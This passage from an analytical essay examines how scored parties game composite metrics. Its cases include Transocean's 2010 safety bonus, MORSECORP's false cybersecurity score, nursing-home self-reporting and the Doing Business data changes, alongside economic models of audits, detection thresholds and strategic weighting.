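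Here x_j is the effort on action j, α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes to component i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the components.

Their main example is a student whose grade combines a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score only. If only one of the two counted, the shortcut would beat studying. With equal weights and constant returns, though, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counted for 80%, an hour of preparing to cheat would add 2.4 points, and the student would cheat. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

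Such weights exist because matching the effect of studying on both pieces of work takes longer with shortcuts. Matching one hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If each shortcut contributed 5 units an hour, matching that hour would take only 48 minutes, and no weights could make studying worthwhile.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. If a set of actions can be replaced by others that do at least as well on every component and take less effort, no rule that rewards higher components can induce that set. If no such replacement exists, some weighted sum of the components can. So if a company's engineers have shortcuts that take very little effort, switching from a weighted average to a geometric mean will not get them to do the real work. The company has to make the shortcuts take more effort, or add a component that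 real work improves and the shortcuts do not.

For example, suppose a company scores both test coverage and mutation score. An hour of writing real tests adds 2 points to each. An hour of writing tests without assertions adds 6 points of coverage, and an hour of declaring surviving mutants equivalent adds 10 points of mutation score. A team can therefore get the same points as an hour of real testing in 32 minutes, 20 on coverage and 12 on mutation score, so no choice of weights makes real testing the best use of its time. If someone outside the team had to approve each declaration, and an hour of declaring mutants equivalent then added only 2.5 points, getting the same points without real testing would take 68 minutes. Real testing would then be the best choice at any weight on coverage between 20% and 33%, even though writing tests without assertions would be as easy as before.

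The evaluator needs to know these rates to find the weights, which is a strong assumption. The result also doesn't help with testing backups. That work adds nothing to any component, so the team can skip it without lowering its score, and no rule based on the existing components can induce the team to do it.

### When unscored qualities are by-products

Scored work can still produce, as a side effect, a quality that the index does not score. Engineers who read each other's changes learn how the rest of the program works, which helps when a colleague leaves or something breaks at night. The index does not measure this knowledge, but engineers gain it by doing the reading that R is meant to record.

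In such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof does not apply, because it assumes that giving up some of the omitted attribute frees resources for a scored one. A team can save time by learning less about the program only if it also reads less, which means fewer real reviews. Wang and Huang's model similarly assumes that the quality of each dimension depends only on the effort aimed at it. They acknowledge that by-products reduce the distortion, but say that some under-investment will remain unless every unscored dimension is fully tied to the scored ones.

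By-products of scored work can reduce the loss of true value. In a variant of the worked example, shared knowledge of the program replaces recovery, with the same true weight of 0.4, and is always as good as the reviewing. Reviews then matter three times as much as testing or security, because they produce two things of value. The team still under-invests in reviews because the score weights do not reflect this, but it loses 6% of the true value instead of 15%.

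However, if engineers approve changes without reading them, R rises and nobody learns anything. Cosmetic compliance therefore does more harm than the scored component indicates, because it also removes the unscored benefits of the real work.

### Transocean's "best year"

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, exploded on 20 April 2010 while drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and caused what gCaptain describes as the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Almost a year later, Transocean told shareholders that by its own statistics 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance" (Gilbert and Tracy, 2011, *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean*).

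The claim came from a filing that explained executive bonuses. In Transocean's formula, safety made up 25% of the target bonus, cash flow 50%, the cost of new rigs 10% and the introduction of a new business software system 15%. The safety part was the average of two measures:

- The *total recordable incident rate* is the number of deaths and of injuries needing more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked.
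- The *total potential severity rate* adds up points for each incident according to how much harm it could have done, from 1 for first aid to 30 for a death, also per 200,000 hours.

Transocean (2011) explained the calculation in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff had questioned the claim:

| | Incident rate | Severity rate | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
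| Target | 0.73 | 38.0 | |
| Result in 2010 | 0.74 | 35.35 | |
| Payout under the formula | 95.2% | 134.8% | 115% |
| Payout after the board committee's decision | 0% | 134.8% | 67.4% |

The severity rate was 7% better than its target, and each 1% of improvement added 5 points to its payout, bringing it to roughly 135%. The board's compensation committee then set the payout for the incident rate to zero because of the deaths. The chief executive, Steven Newman, received $139,378 for safety instead of $239,232.

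Safety therefore contributed 16.9 points (25% of 67.4) to the overall bonus. Cash flow and new rigs contributed nothing, and the software system contributed 28 points under the scales in Transocean's amended filing. The total was 44.8% of the target bonus. Without the committee's decision, it would have been 56.8%. Safety had a nominal weight of 25%, but it would have supplied just over half of the executives' bonus in the year of the disaster because the financial measures had done so badly.

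### How two rates absorbed a disaster

Transocean's statistics counted nine of the 11 deaths, and the result was still good. They left out the other two men, who worked for other companies, because the severity rate covered only incidents involving Transocean's own employees. Barr's claim in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (*Fortune*, 2011) that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths is therefore correct only for those two.

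According to Transocean's letter, the Deepwater Horizon had 383 severity points over 113,032 hours in 2010, a rate of 677.7. The fleet of about 130 rigs had 7,133 points over 40.4 million hours, a rate of 35.35. Without the Deepwater Horizon, the fleet's rate would have fallen only to 33.5. Under the formula, that difference cost the executives about 3% of their target bonus. The nine deaths also raised the incident rate by about 0.04, which cost them roughly another 3%. Another 17 deaths, at 30 points each, would still have left the severity rate below its target.

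The incident rate was even less sensitive to an accident's severity, because a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches. The nine deaths that year counted as nine of the fleet's about 150 recordable incidents.

From 2007 to 2010, the incident rate fell every year while the number of deaths rose:

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Incident rate | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
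| Severity rate | 32.79 | 34.01 | 41.49 | 35.35 |

Transocean had already reported a "best-ever" incident rate for 2009, when four employees died. The company changed how it calculated the severity rate that year, so the lower rates for 2007 and 2008 don't necessarily contradict its claim about 2010. By the new method, the 2008 rate would have been about 43.5. But the company had tracked this measure for only four years, which is too little history for calling any year its best to mean much.

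The incident rate looked more useful over the longer period the letter covers. Its correlation with the number of deaths was 0.50 from 2000 to 2009, but adding 2010 reduces this to 0.19. Neither figure is reliable with so few years, and the size of the fleet changed through mergers and a sale. Still, someone who compared the incident rate with deaths back in 2009 could reasonably have found it encouraging.

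Injury rates miss rare disasters partly because common injuries and blowouts can have different causes. Better gloves and tidier decks prevent many injuries without making a blowout less likely. As Transocean described them, neither rate tracked the condition of the equipment meant to stop a blowout.

Counting disasters would not solve this, because they are too rare. Suppose that each of 130 rigs has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a blowout in a given year. The fleet has a 94% chance of a year without one. If the risk on every rig doubled, the chance would still be 88%. Even ten years without a blowout would be weak evidence of the lower risk, since the fleet would have a 52% chance of that at the lower risk and a 27% chance at the higher one.

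### Was it gaming or omission?

The filings contain no evidence that anyone at Transocean hid injuries or changed the figures to earn a bonus. Rig managers had some opportunity to do so, because they completed the incident reports from which the company calculated severity, subject to review. But the safety score can be explained without manipulation. It left out the risk of a blowout, and averaging over 40 million hours diluted the harm when one happened.

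It is harder to tell whether the bonus also drew effort away from preventing blowouts, as the multitask model predicts. The formula rewarded executives for reducing injuries, put twice as much weight on cash flow, and had no separate reward for well control. But the bonus figures do not show how managers spent their time and money, so they cannot establish that the formula changed anyone's behaviour.

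The committee had discretion to correct for what the formula missed. The original filing said only that a death "may override the safety performance measure". After two deaths in 2008, the committee paid nothing for safety, and after four in 2009 it paid the executives no bonus. After nine in 2010, it cancelled half of the safety measure, citing the deaths but also the improved statistics. A fixed rule that any death reduces the safety payout to zero would have cut the 2010 bonus from 44.8% of target to 28%. Such a rule would have made the payout harder to defend as a reward for safety, though nobody could have used it in 2009 to tell that a blowout was likely.

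Transocean apologised within days for wording that "may have been insensitive". In August 2011, it sent the SEC a revised text, claiming only that it had lowered the two rates. The staff then asked for the number of deaths and the Deepwater Horizon's own severity rate, and Transocean added a table of deaths and the range of rates across its rigs, from zero to 677.7. Shareholders could now see the rig that the average had hidden, but only because it had already exploded. A table of the same two rates from early 2010 would not have shown the risk of a blowout.

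## False inputs and what audits can do about them

Transocean's statistics left out most of the risk but, as far as the filings show, were accurate. Cosmetic compliance with a security check still involves running the scan. False reporting goes further than both, and weights, floors and caps do not protect against it, because a formula processes a false figure the same way as a true one.

### The US Defense Department's score for contractors

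Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US military must meet 110 security requirements in a standard called NIST SP 800-171 (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology). The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives the rules for turning them into one number. A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet:

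| Points lost | Number of requirements | What could happen without it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 44 | Serious misuse of the network, or theft of data | Limiting access to authorised users |
| 3 | 14 | Specific, confined damage | Encrypting information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect damage | Preventing reuse of old user identifiers |
| No score possible | 1 | Assessors have nothing to assess | A written system security plan |

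The 44 five-point requirements include multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password) and encryption. A company that has partly met either one loses 3 points for it instead of 5. A company with a security plan and nothing else would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313, or −203.

Suppose a company does not control the use of USB sticks and other removable media (5 points), has multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users (3 points), and lets people reuse old identifiers (1 point). Its score falls from 110 to 101. If it has no plan of action for fixing each gap, it loses another 3 points and scores 98. A plan does not restore the points lost for the gap, because a requirement counts as unmet until the company has finished the work.

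Some rules leave room for judgement. A "temporary deficiency" that the company is fixing counts as implemented, and there is no standard limit on how long it may last. The current regulation, published in the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, has the same deductions and also counts a requirement as met if it does not apply to the company. In a self-assessment, the company makes these judgements itself, so generous readings as well as lies can inflate its score.

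A company can also largely make up for a serious failure with points from other requirements. According to the methodology, failing to limit access to authorised users "renders all the other Access Control requirements ineffective". Yet a company that fails only this requirement scores 105. If it lost the points for all 22 access-control requirements, it would score 56.

The Department assigns each score a confidence level of "Low" for a self-assessment, "Medium" for a review of the company's security plan by trained government staff, or "High" for a thorough examination of the evidence, preferably on site. Staff doing a Medium review can tell when a plan describes inadequate security, but they would probably not notice if the company lacked the good security its plan describes.

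### MORSECORP: 104 reported, −142 found

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its cybersecurity. It agreed to settle for $4.6 million in March 2025.

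A score of −142 means MORSECORP lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose. The 3-point and 1-point requirements account for at most 93 of those, so if the consultant followed the standard method, the company had failed at least 32 of the 44 most serious requirements. It must have failed at least 56 requirements in all.

MORSECORP admitted the two scores and the dates. It also admitted three other things:

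- It had not fully implemented the required controls between January 2018 and February 2023.
- Until January 2021, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems.
- From January 2018 to September 2022, it used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the required security standards.

The government also alleged that MORSECORP submitted false claims for payment while knowing that it did not comply, which would violate the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The settlement resolved that allegation without a trial. The admitted facts do not include what anyone at the company believed in January 2021, so the score of 104 could have started as a very large but honest mistake, although that would not explain why the company left it in place after July 2022.

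The consultant's assessment was apparently sound, but it did not help the Defense Department for almost a year because the consultant reported to MORSECORP, which did not pass the result on.

In September 2025, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle allegations that included reporting a false score of 98 for the whole Georgia Tech campus in December 2020. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system to which the score could apply. Unlike MORSECORP's settlement, this one included no admitted facts about the score. Other cybersecurity settlements, including the $8.4 million settlement that Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay in May 2025, have concerned missing protections rather than a false score.

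### Third-party certification in late 2026

The Defense Department had planned to rely less on self-assessment. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, some contracts would require a certificate from a private assessment firm, which the contractor would choose and pay. A company with a score of 88 could get a conditional certificate if nearly all its gaps were 1-point requirements, but it had to close them within 180 days. In effect, companies had to meet most of the higher-weighted requirements as well as reach a minimum total score.

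Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) gives the original timetable. Private certification would start on 10 November 2026, government assessments for the most sensitive contracts would follow a year later, and by November 2028 every contract would require one of the programme's three levels.

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended the private certification phase. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and says the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that a second memo directed officials to remove certification requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts. Self-assessments remain mandatory, and the government still conducts some assessments itself.

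The cost argument has some merit. Regulatory Oversight (2026), another legal blog, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. Assessors were also scarce. In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only about 100, while experts thought the programme needed thousands.

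SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to the Department's review supported the suspension, which is unsurprising because they came from contractors affected by the programme. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has the opposite interest, argues that third-party verification has no substitute and that self-assessment has already failed.

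By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* that a Florida assessment firm has sued over the suspension, claiming that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking.

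In the meantime, the Department relies mainly on the kind of score in which it has "Low" confidence. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these scores have reached a record high, while the contractors who report them doubt their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar gap in two surveys by companies that sell security and compliance products. Some of the rise may be real, because many contractors had spent the previous year preparing for certification, but it's hard to tell how much without outside assessments.

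### Nursing homes that reported their own staffing

The US government's star ratings for nursing homes show what can happen when a regulator replaces one self-reported input. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, introduced the ratings in December 2008. They combine inspection results, staffing levels, and quality measures such as how many residents have suffered a major injury in a fall. For the first decade, state inspectors supplied the inspection results and the homes supplied almost everything else.

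A nursing home's overall rating started from its inspection stars. It could gain one star for a staffing rating of four or five, and another for a quality rating of five. A home with three inspection stars could therefore reach five using staffing and quality data it had reported itself. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) found that gaining stars was associated with higher profits among homes in California, and concluded that some homes had inflated their reports.

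*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used hospital bills to check one of the quality measures. It identified 150,828 falls that seriously injured nursing-home residents and sent them to hospital. The homes had reported 57.5% of these falls. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the missing reports, but an unreported fall affects the rating in the same way whether the home hid it or forgot to record it.

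Nursing homes' staffing figures used to come from a form that covered the two weeks before an inspection. From July 2016, homes had to submit the hours each employee worked each day, in a format that auditors could compare with payroll records. Medicare began using these figures in the ratings in April 2018. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the old and new figures in July 2018. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing figures under the new system, and the average decrease was 12%.

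Some of those seven in ten homes may have reported truthfully. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) found that staffing rose around the time of inspections and was much lower at weekends. A home that brought in extra nurses for the inspection could have filled in the old form accurately and still given a misleading picture of the year. Daily payroll figures help with both false and unrepresentative reports, because they are harder to falsify and cover every day. Employees and the tax authorities notice if pay is wrong, so a home that invents nurses has to keep several sets of records consistent.

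The change did not affect the figures on falls, which nursing homes still reported themselves. The study by Sanghavi and colleagues suggests a similar remedy, which is to use the bills hospitals send to Medicare, since hospitals send them for reasons unrelated to a nursing home's rating.

### When the index maker changes the data

Most audits look for lies by the organisations being scored, but the World Bank's own staff changed the data in its *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company.

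A draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), which the Bank commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, senior officials wanted a better result for China while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Staff first tested changes to the method, such as including data from Hong Kong. They then changed some of China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the published report ranked China 78th.

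WilmerHale found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers had pressed staff to make specific changes. Georgieva denied acting improperly. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she by then led, reviewed the matter in October 2021 and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The Bank had already published corrections in December 2020. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd, and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th, so the altered data had lowered Azerbaijan's score. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

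Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed any of this, because anyone who recomputed China's rank from the published data would have got 78th. An auditor would have needed the original questionnaires from local lawyers and accountants, and a record of who changed which answers and why. A software company that computes its own index has the same weakness. If the head of engineering can edit the results and earns a bonus based on them, checking that each team submitted honest figures is not enough.

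### How likely does detection have to be?

A simple model of lying compares what the liar gains with what it expects to lose. Let G be the gain from a false score, F the penalty for a liar who is caught, and p the probability of getting caught. An organisation that cares only about money has no reason to lie if:

p × F ≥ G, or p ≥ G / F

Nobody has published what MORSECORP gained from its score. Suppose a company would gain $1 million from a false score and would have to pay $4.6 million if caught. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $460,000, so the company profits on average by lying. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of detection is above about 22% (1 / 4.6).

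The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Detection needed |
| --- | --- |
| Gain of $1 million, penalty of $4.6 million | 21.7% |
| The company also has to give up the gain if caught | 17.9% |
| Honest companies have a 5% chance of paying the penalty by mistake | 26.7% |
| The penalty is three times the gain | 33.3% |
| The company can pay only $2 million before going bankrupt | 50.0% |

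The second row uses G / (G + F). The third counts only the risk of a penalty that lying adds, so p − 0.05 must be at least 21.7%. This is one reason an unreliable audit deters less than a reliable one with the same detection rate. The fourth row reflects the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government's loss equals the company's gain, the threshold is about a third whatever the size of the contract.

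Detection here includes every step from the false score to the payment. If a false score has a 50% chance of being discovered, the government has a 60% chance of pursuing the case once it is discovered, and a pursued case has a 70% chance of ending in a win or settlement, the probability of detection, p, is only 21%, which is just too low in the first row.

The path can take years, though, and a false score may be discoverable the whole time. If the score stays in place for three years, a 7.8% chance of discovery each year is enough to reach 21.7% overall. MORSECORP's score remained in the Department's system for about two and a half years.

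The model leaves out the people who enter the figure. A manager who gets a $50,000 bonus for a high score may have moved to another company by the time the first one settles. The penalty on the first company then deters the manager only if that company can itself detect and punish the lie. Also, many people would not lie even if they would profit, so dishonesty is probably less common than the model predicts.

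Deterrence also doesn't prevent or correct honest mistakes. A company that mistakenly believes its score is 104 won't correct it, however high the penalty, whereas an outside assessment would reveal the error.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and this one received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. The Georgia Tech case also began with a lawsuit by two people who had worked on its cybersecurity. Insiders can often see that a score is false without an audit, because they know which of the reported controls exist.

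The reward raises p at little cost to the government, which pays only when it recovers money. *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, warns that the legal risk from inaccurate self-assessments continues during the suspension and may grow.

But the system works only if someone knows about the lie and is willing to report it. Staff on *Doing Business* told WilmerHale that they had feared retaliation, and the Bank's review came nearly three years after it published China's altered rank. The staff could not expect a reward for reporting. An engineer who sees a colleague enter a false scan result in a company's internal index usually can't expect one either, because the False Claims Act covers only claims on government money.

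### Random checks

A regulator can also raise p by checking scores at random. If a check always finds a lie and the penalty always follows, checking 22% of companies would deter the company in the first row of the table just as effectively as checking all of them. If each check cost $593,800, the Small Business Administration's estimate for certification, checking 22% would cost about $131,000 per company, averaged over all companies. The government could also pay for the checks so that small firms would not have to.

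Each check can be much smaller than a full assessment and still catch a large lie. A company that claims a score of 104 is claiming to meet at least 104 of the 110 requirements. If its true score is −142, at least 50 of those claims must be false. An inspector who picked five claims at random and asked for evidence would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false claim. If MORSECORP's security in January 2021 was as poor as the July 2022 assessment found, a visit of perhaps a day would very likely have exposed the false score then.

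Small lies are much harder to catch this way. If a company makes one false claim about 110 requirements, five random checks have a 4.5% chance of finding it. The inspector would have to check 24 to reach 22%. It therefore makes sense to check the 5-point requirements more often, but the others still need some checks, because a company can safely lie about any item it knows is exempt from checking.

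The inspector, not the company, has to choose what to check. Short notice helps because it gives companies less time to prepare, as nursing homes did when they increased staffing around inspections. Statistical screening for suspicious scores can help a regulator decide where to look first, but a regulator that inspected only companies with unusual figures would miss those that were careful to report false but ordinary ones.

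### Who pays the assessor?

Under the suspended CMMC rules, contractors would choose and pay the firms that certified them. An assessor who fails a client may lose that client, and others if they hear about it. This incentive also lowers p, because the assessor can notice a false claim and let it pass.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

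The experiment randomly assigned some plants to a different audit system. This system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked their work by repeating some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid them more for accuracy. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the change in payment.

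Pollution auditing in Gujarat differs from US cybersecurity assessment, where assessors need accreditation and could be sued for a false certificate, but nobody has shown that those safeguards are enough. The Defense Department could adopt most of the Gujarat system without changing the 110 requirements or the score. Contractors could pay into a common fund, the Department could assign the assessors, and government staff could repeat a small share of the assessments.

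Random assignment would matter more if there were more assessors. There are only about 100 now, and contractors face a long queue, so an assessor who loses a client can easily find another. Thousands of assessors would reduce waiting times and fees, but they would have to compete for clients, and a contractor with a weak score could look for a lenient assessor.

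## Choosing weights when the scored parties respond to them

Audits can catch false figures, but someone still has to decide how much each true figure should count. Albrecht and Reitmann asked developers how much each should count. A software company could instead fit the weights to past data, by calculating which weights on coverage, reviews and security would have best predicted how its old releases performed in use. But that data comes from a period when nobody gained anything from a high score. Once a bonus depends on the score, teams push up whatever the formula rewards, some much more than others, which usually makes the fitted weights too large.

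### One feature

The simplest model has a single *feature*, which is the economists' word for a component:

x = η + d

Here η (eta) is the level the feature would have if nobody tried to raise it, and d is how much the team distorts it. Distortion costs the team d²/(2δ), where δ (delta) is the team's ability to distort. Each extra unit costs more than the last, and a higher δ makes distortion cheaper. The company then sets an amount, such as a bonus, that rises by b for every unit of x. One more unit of distortion brings the team b and costs it d/δ, so the team stops at d = bδ.

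The company wants its decision to match the team's true quality, which in this example is η itself. Suppose that η and δ vary independently between teams, each with a variance of 1, and that the company subtracts the average effect of distortion from everyone's result. Then:

mean squared error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The (1 − b)² term is the loss from responding too weakly to real differences in quality, and the b⁴ term is the loss from rewarding differences in the ability to distort.

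| Choice of weight | b | Loss from responding too weakly | Loss from distortion | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit to old data | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Commitment | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Nobody distorted anything in the old data, so x equalled η and the best weight was 1. If the company keeps that weight after it starts paying bonuses, its decisions are no better than if it treated every team alike.

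Distortion does this damage only because teams differ in their ability to distort. If every team had δ = 3, each would add 3 to x at a weight of 1, and the company would subtract 3 and lose no information. But a team with η = 1 and δ = 2 and a team with η = 0 and δ = 3 both have x = 3, so the company cannot tell them apart.

The obvious response is to collect new data and refit the weight. When teams respond to a weight b, the best-fitting new weight is 1/(1 + b²). Starting from 1, this gives 0.5. Teams then distort the feature less, so it becomes more informative and the next fit gives 0.8, then 0.61, and so on until the weight settles at 0.68. At this equilibrium, new data give the company no reason to change the weight.

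The company can still do better by committing to a lower weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that this holds generally in models of this kind. The equilibrium weight is already the best one for the data at hand, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm. But teams respond by distorting less, and the gain from that outweighs the harm. In the example, the best committed weight solves 2b³ + b = 1, which gives about 0.59, and teams spend 25% less on distortion than at the equilibrium.

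Keeping to the lower weight takes some discipline, because a weight of 0.74 fits the data produced under 0.59 better than 0.59 does. If the company switched to 0.74 after the teams had acted, its error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26, but once teams expected 0.74, the error would rise to 0.37. A company that refits its weights every year is therefore likely to drift back towards the equilibrium, and each change will look like an improvement.

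Competition can make commitment impossible. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a market with many banks, where a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage. A company that scores its own releases, or a government that is the only buyer, doesn't have this problem.

To lower b, the company has to either make the decision less sensitive to the score, for example by paying a smaller bonus per point, or shift weight from an easily distorted component to the others. Using smaller numbers in the formula is not enough, because halving all three weights in the invented index and moving the pass mark from 80 to 40 would change nothing.

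### Higher stakes

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) shows that raising the stakes has the same effect as multiplying everyone's ability to distort. Suppose the company triples what a team gains from a given decision. The variance of δ becomes 9, and the error becomes (1 − b)² + 9b⁴. Keeping the old weight of 1 now gives an error of 9, compared with 1 if the feature is ignored. The equilibrium weight falls to 0.40, with an error of 0.60, and the best committed weight falls to 0.33, with an error of 0.56. So even with a well-chosen weight, the same feature reduces error much less when the stakes are higher.

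Refitting also no longer converges. The weight eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13, with errors of 5.24 and 0.76 respectively. When the weight is low, teams barely distort the feature, so it looks reliable and the company raises the weight, which brings the distortion back. In this example, the cycle appears whenever the standard deviation of δ is above 2.

### Several features

Most scores combine several features, and often one organisation computes the score and another uses it. In Ball's model, an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring firm, sees all the features and commits to a formula. A decision-maker, such as a bank, sees only the score and does whatever seems best based on it. The score therefore has to be right on average. If borrowers with a score of 70 had an average quality of 75, the bank would adjust for the difference, and borrowers would expect it to.

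Suppose a buyer estimates a contractor's security from two features. One comes from an outside team's test, which contractors cannot distort. The other comes from the contractor's own scan, and contractors' ability to distort it has a standard deviation of 5. Without distortion, each feature would equal true security plus an independent error. True security and both errors each have a variance of 1.

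| Rule | Weight on outside test | Weight on own scan | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit to old data | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.642 |
| Drop the contractor's scan | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Equilibrium when the buyer sees both features | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Best score when the buyer sees only the score | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.395 |
| Buyer can commit to a rule | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.394 |

Dropping the scan works better than keeping the old weights, but keeping it with a reduced weight works better still, because even a feature that contractors distort heavily can contain some information.

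The best score puts a weight of 0.43 on the outside test and 0.17 on the scan. Under that score, a buyer who could see both features would want weights of 0.39 and 0.22. In Ball's terms, the score *underweights* the scan and *overweights* the outside test. The intermediary lowers the weight on the scan to discourage distortion. If it did only that, the score would respond too little to real differences in security, and the buyer would scale it up, which would restore the reward for distortion. The intermediary prevents this by raising the weight on the outside test until the score is right on average.

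Ball also works out which features a score should underweight most. For features with independent errors, the order depends on the ratio

τ = σ_ε³ / σ_δ

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the feature's natural error and σ_δ is that of the ability to distort it. The lower τ is, the more the score should underweight the feature. It makes sense that large differences in the ability to distort have this effect. It is more surprising that accuracy does too, but an accurate feature starts with a large weight, which makes it worth distorting. It still gets a larger weight than a less accurate feature that is equally easy to distort, only smaller than the data would justify.

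### Should the decision-maker see the components?

In this model, hiding the components from the buyer improves the buyer's decisions. A buyer who saw the outside test and the scan separately would go back to the weights that fit best. Contractors would expect this, and the error would rise from 0.395 to 0.400. A buyer who sees only the score cannot change the weights. This differs from keeping the scoring rules secret, because the contractors know the formula throughout.

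The gain is tiny, though, and with the parameters of Ball's two-feature example it is even smaller, about 0.0005 on an error of 0.377. It disappears if distortion makes every feature less informative by the same factor. Most of the benefit in the table comes from abandoning the old weights, which a buyer can do while still seeing every component.

Ball's buyer also cares only about the average squared error in a single quantity. A buyer who could suffer a serious loss from one very bad component has a stronger reason to look at that component, or at least to have the intermediary enforce a minimum score for it. For a safety index, I think that reason outweighs an accuracy improvement of about 1%.

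### Random weights

Ball shows that making the weights unpredictable does not reduce distortion in the model. Teams care only about the average decision they expect, so they respond to the average weight, and the randomness just makes the decisions less accurate. In the one-feature example, if the company tosses a coin to choose between weights of 0.39 and 0.79, the average is still 0.59 and teams distort exactly as before, but the error rises from 0.29 to 0.34.

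The result depends on teams being indifferent to risk. A team that dislikes uncertainty might put less effort into distortion if the payoff is uncertain, and Ball cites work by Ederer and colleagues on random rewards of this kind. The result also covers only rules whose expected score is a linear function of the features, which excludes pass marks. Frankel and Kartik cite a paper in which Braverman and Garg argue for random decisions when the outcome is yes or no.

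Random inspections are a different matter, because they leave the score itself as accurate as before.

### When a cleaner metric increases gaming

A company could also make the feature harder to distort, for example by excluding trivial code from its coverage figures. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that such a partial improvement can increase gaming when scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric. People then trust the cleaner metric more, which raises the reward for gaming faster than the cleaning reduces it.

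A small change to the one-feature model produces the same pattern. Let only a share g of a team's gaming effort reach the metric, and let the standard deviation of δ be 10. The company uses the equilibrium weight each time:

| Share of gaming that reaches the metric | Weight | Gaming effort, as a multiple of δ | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
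| 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

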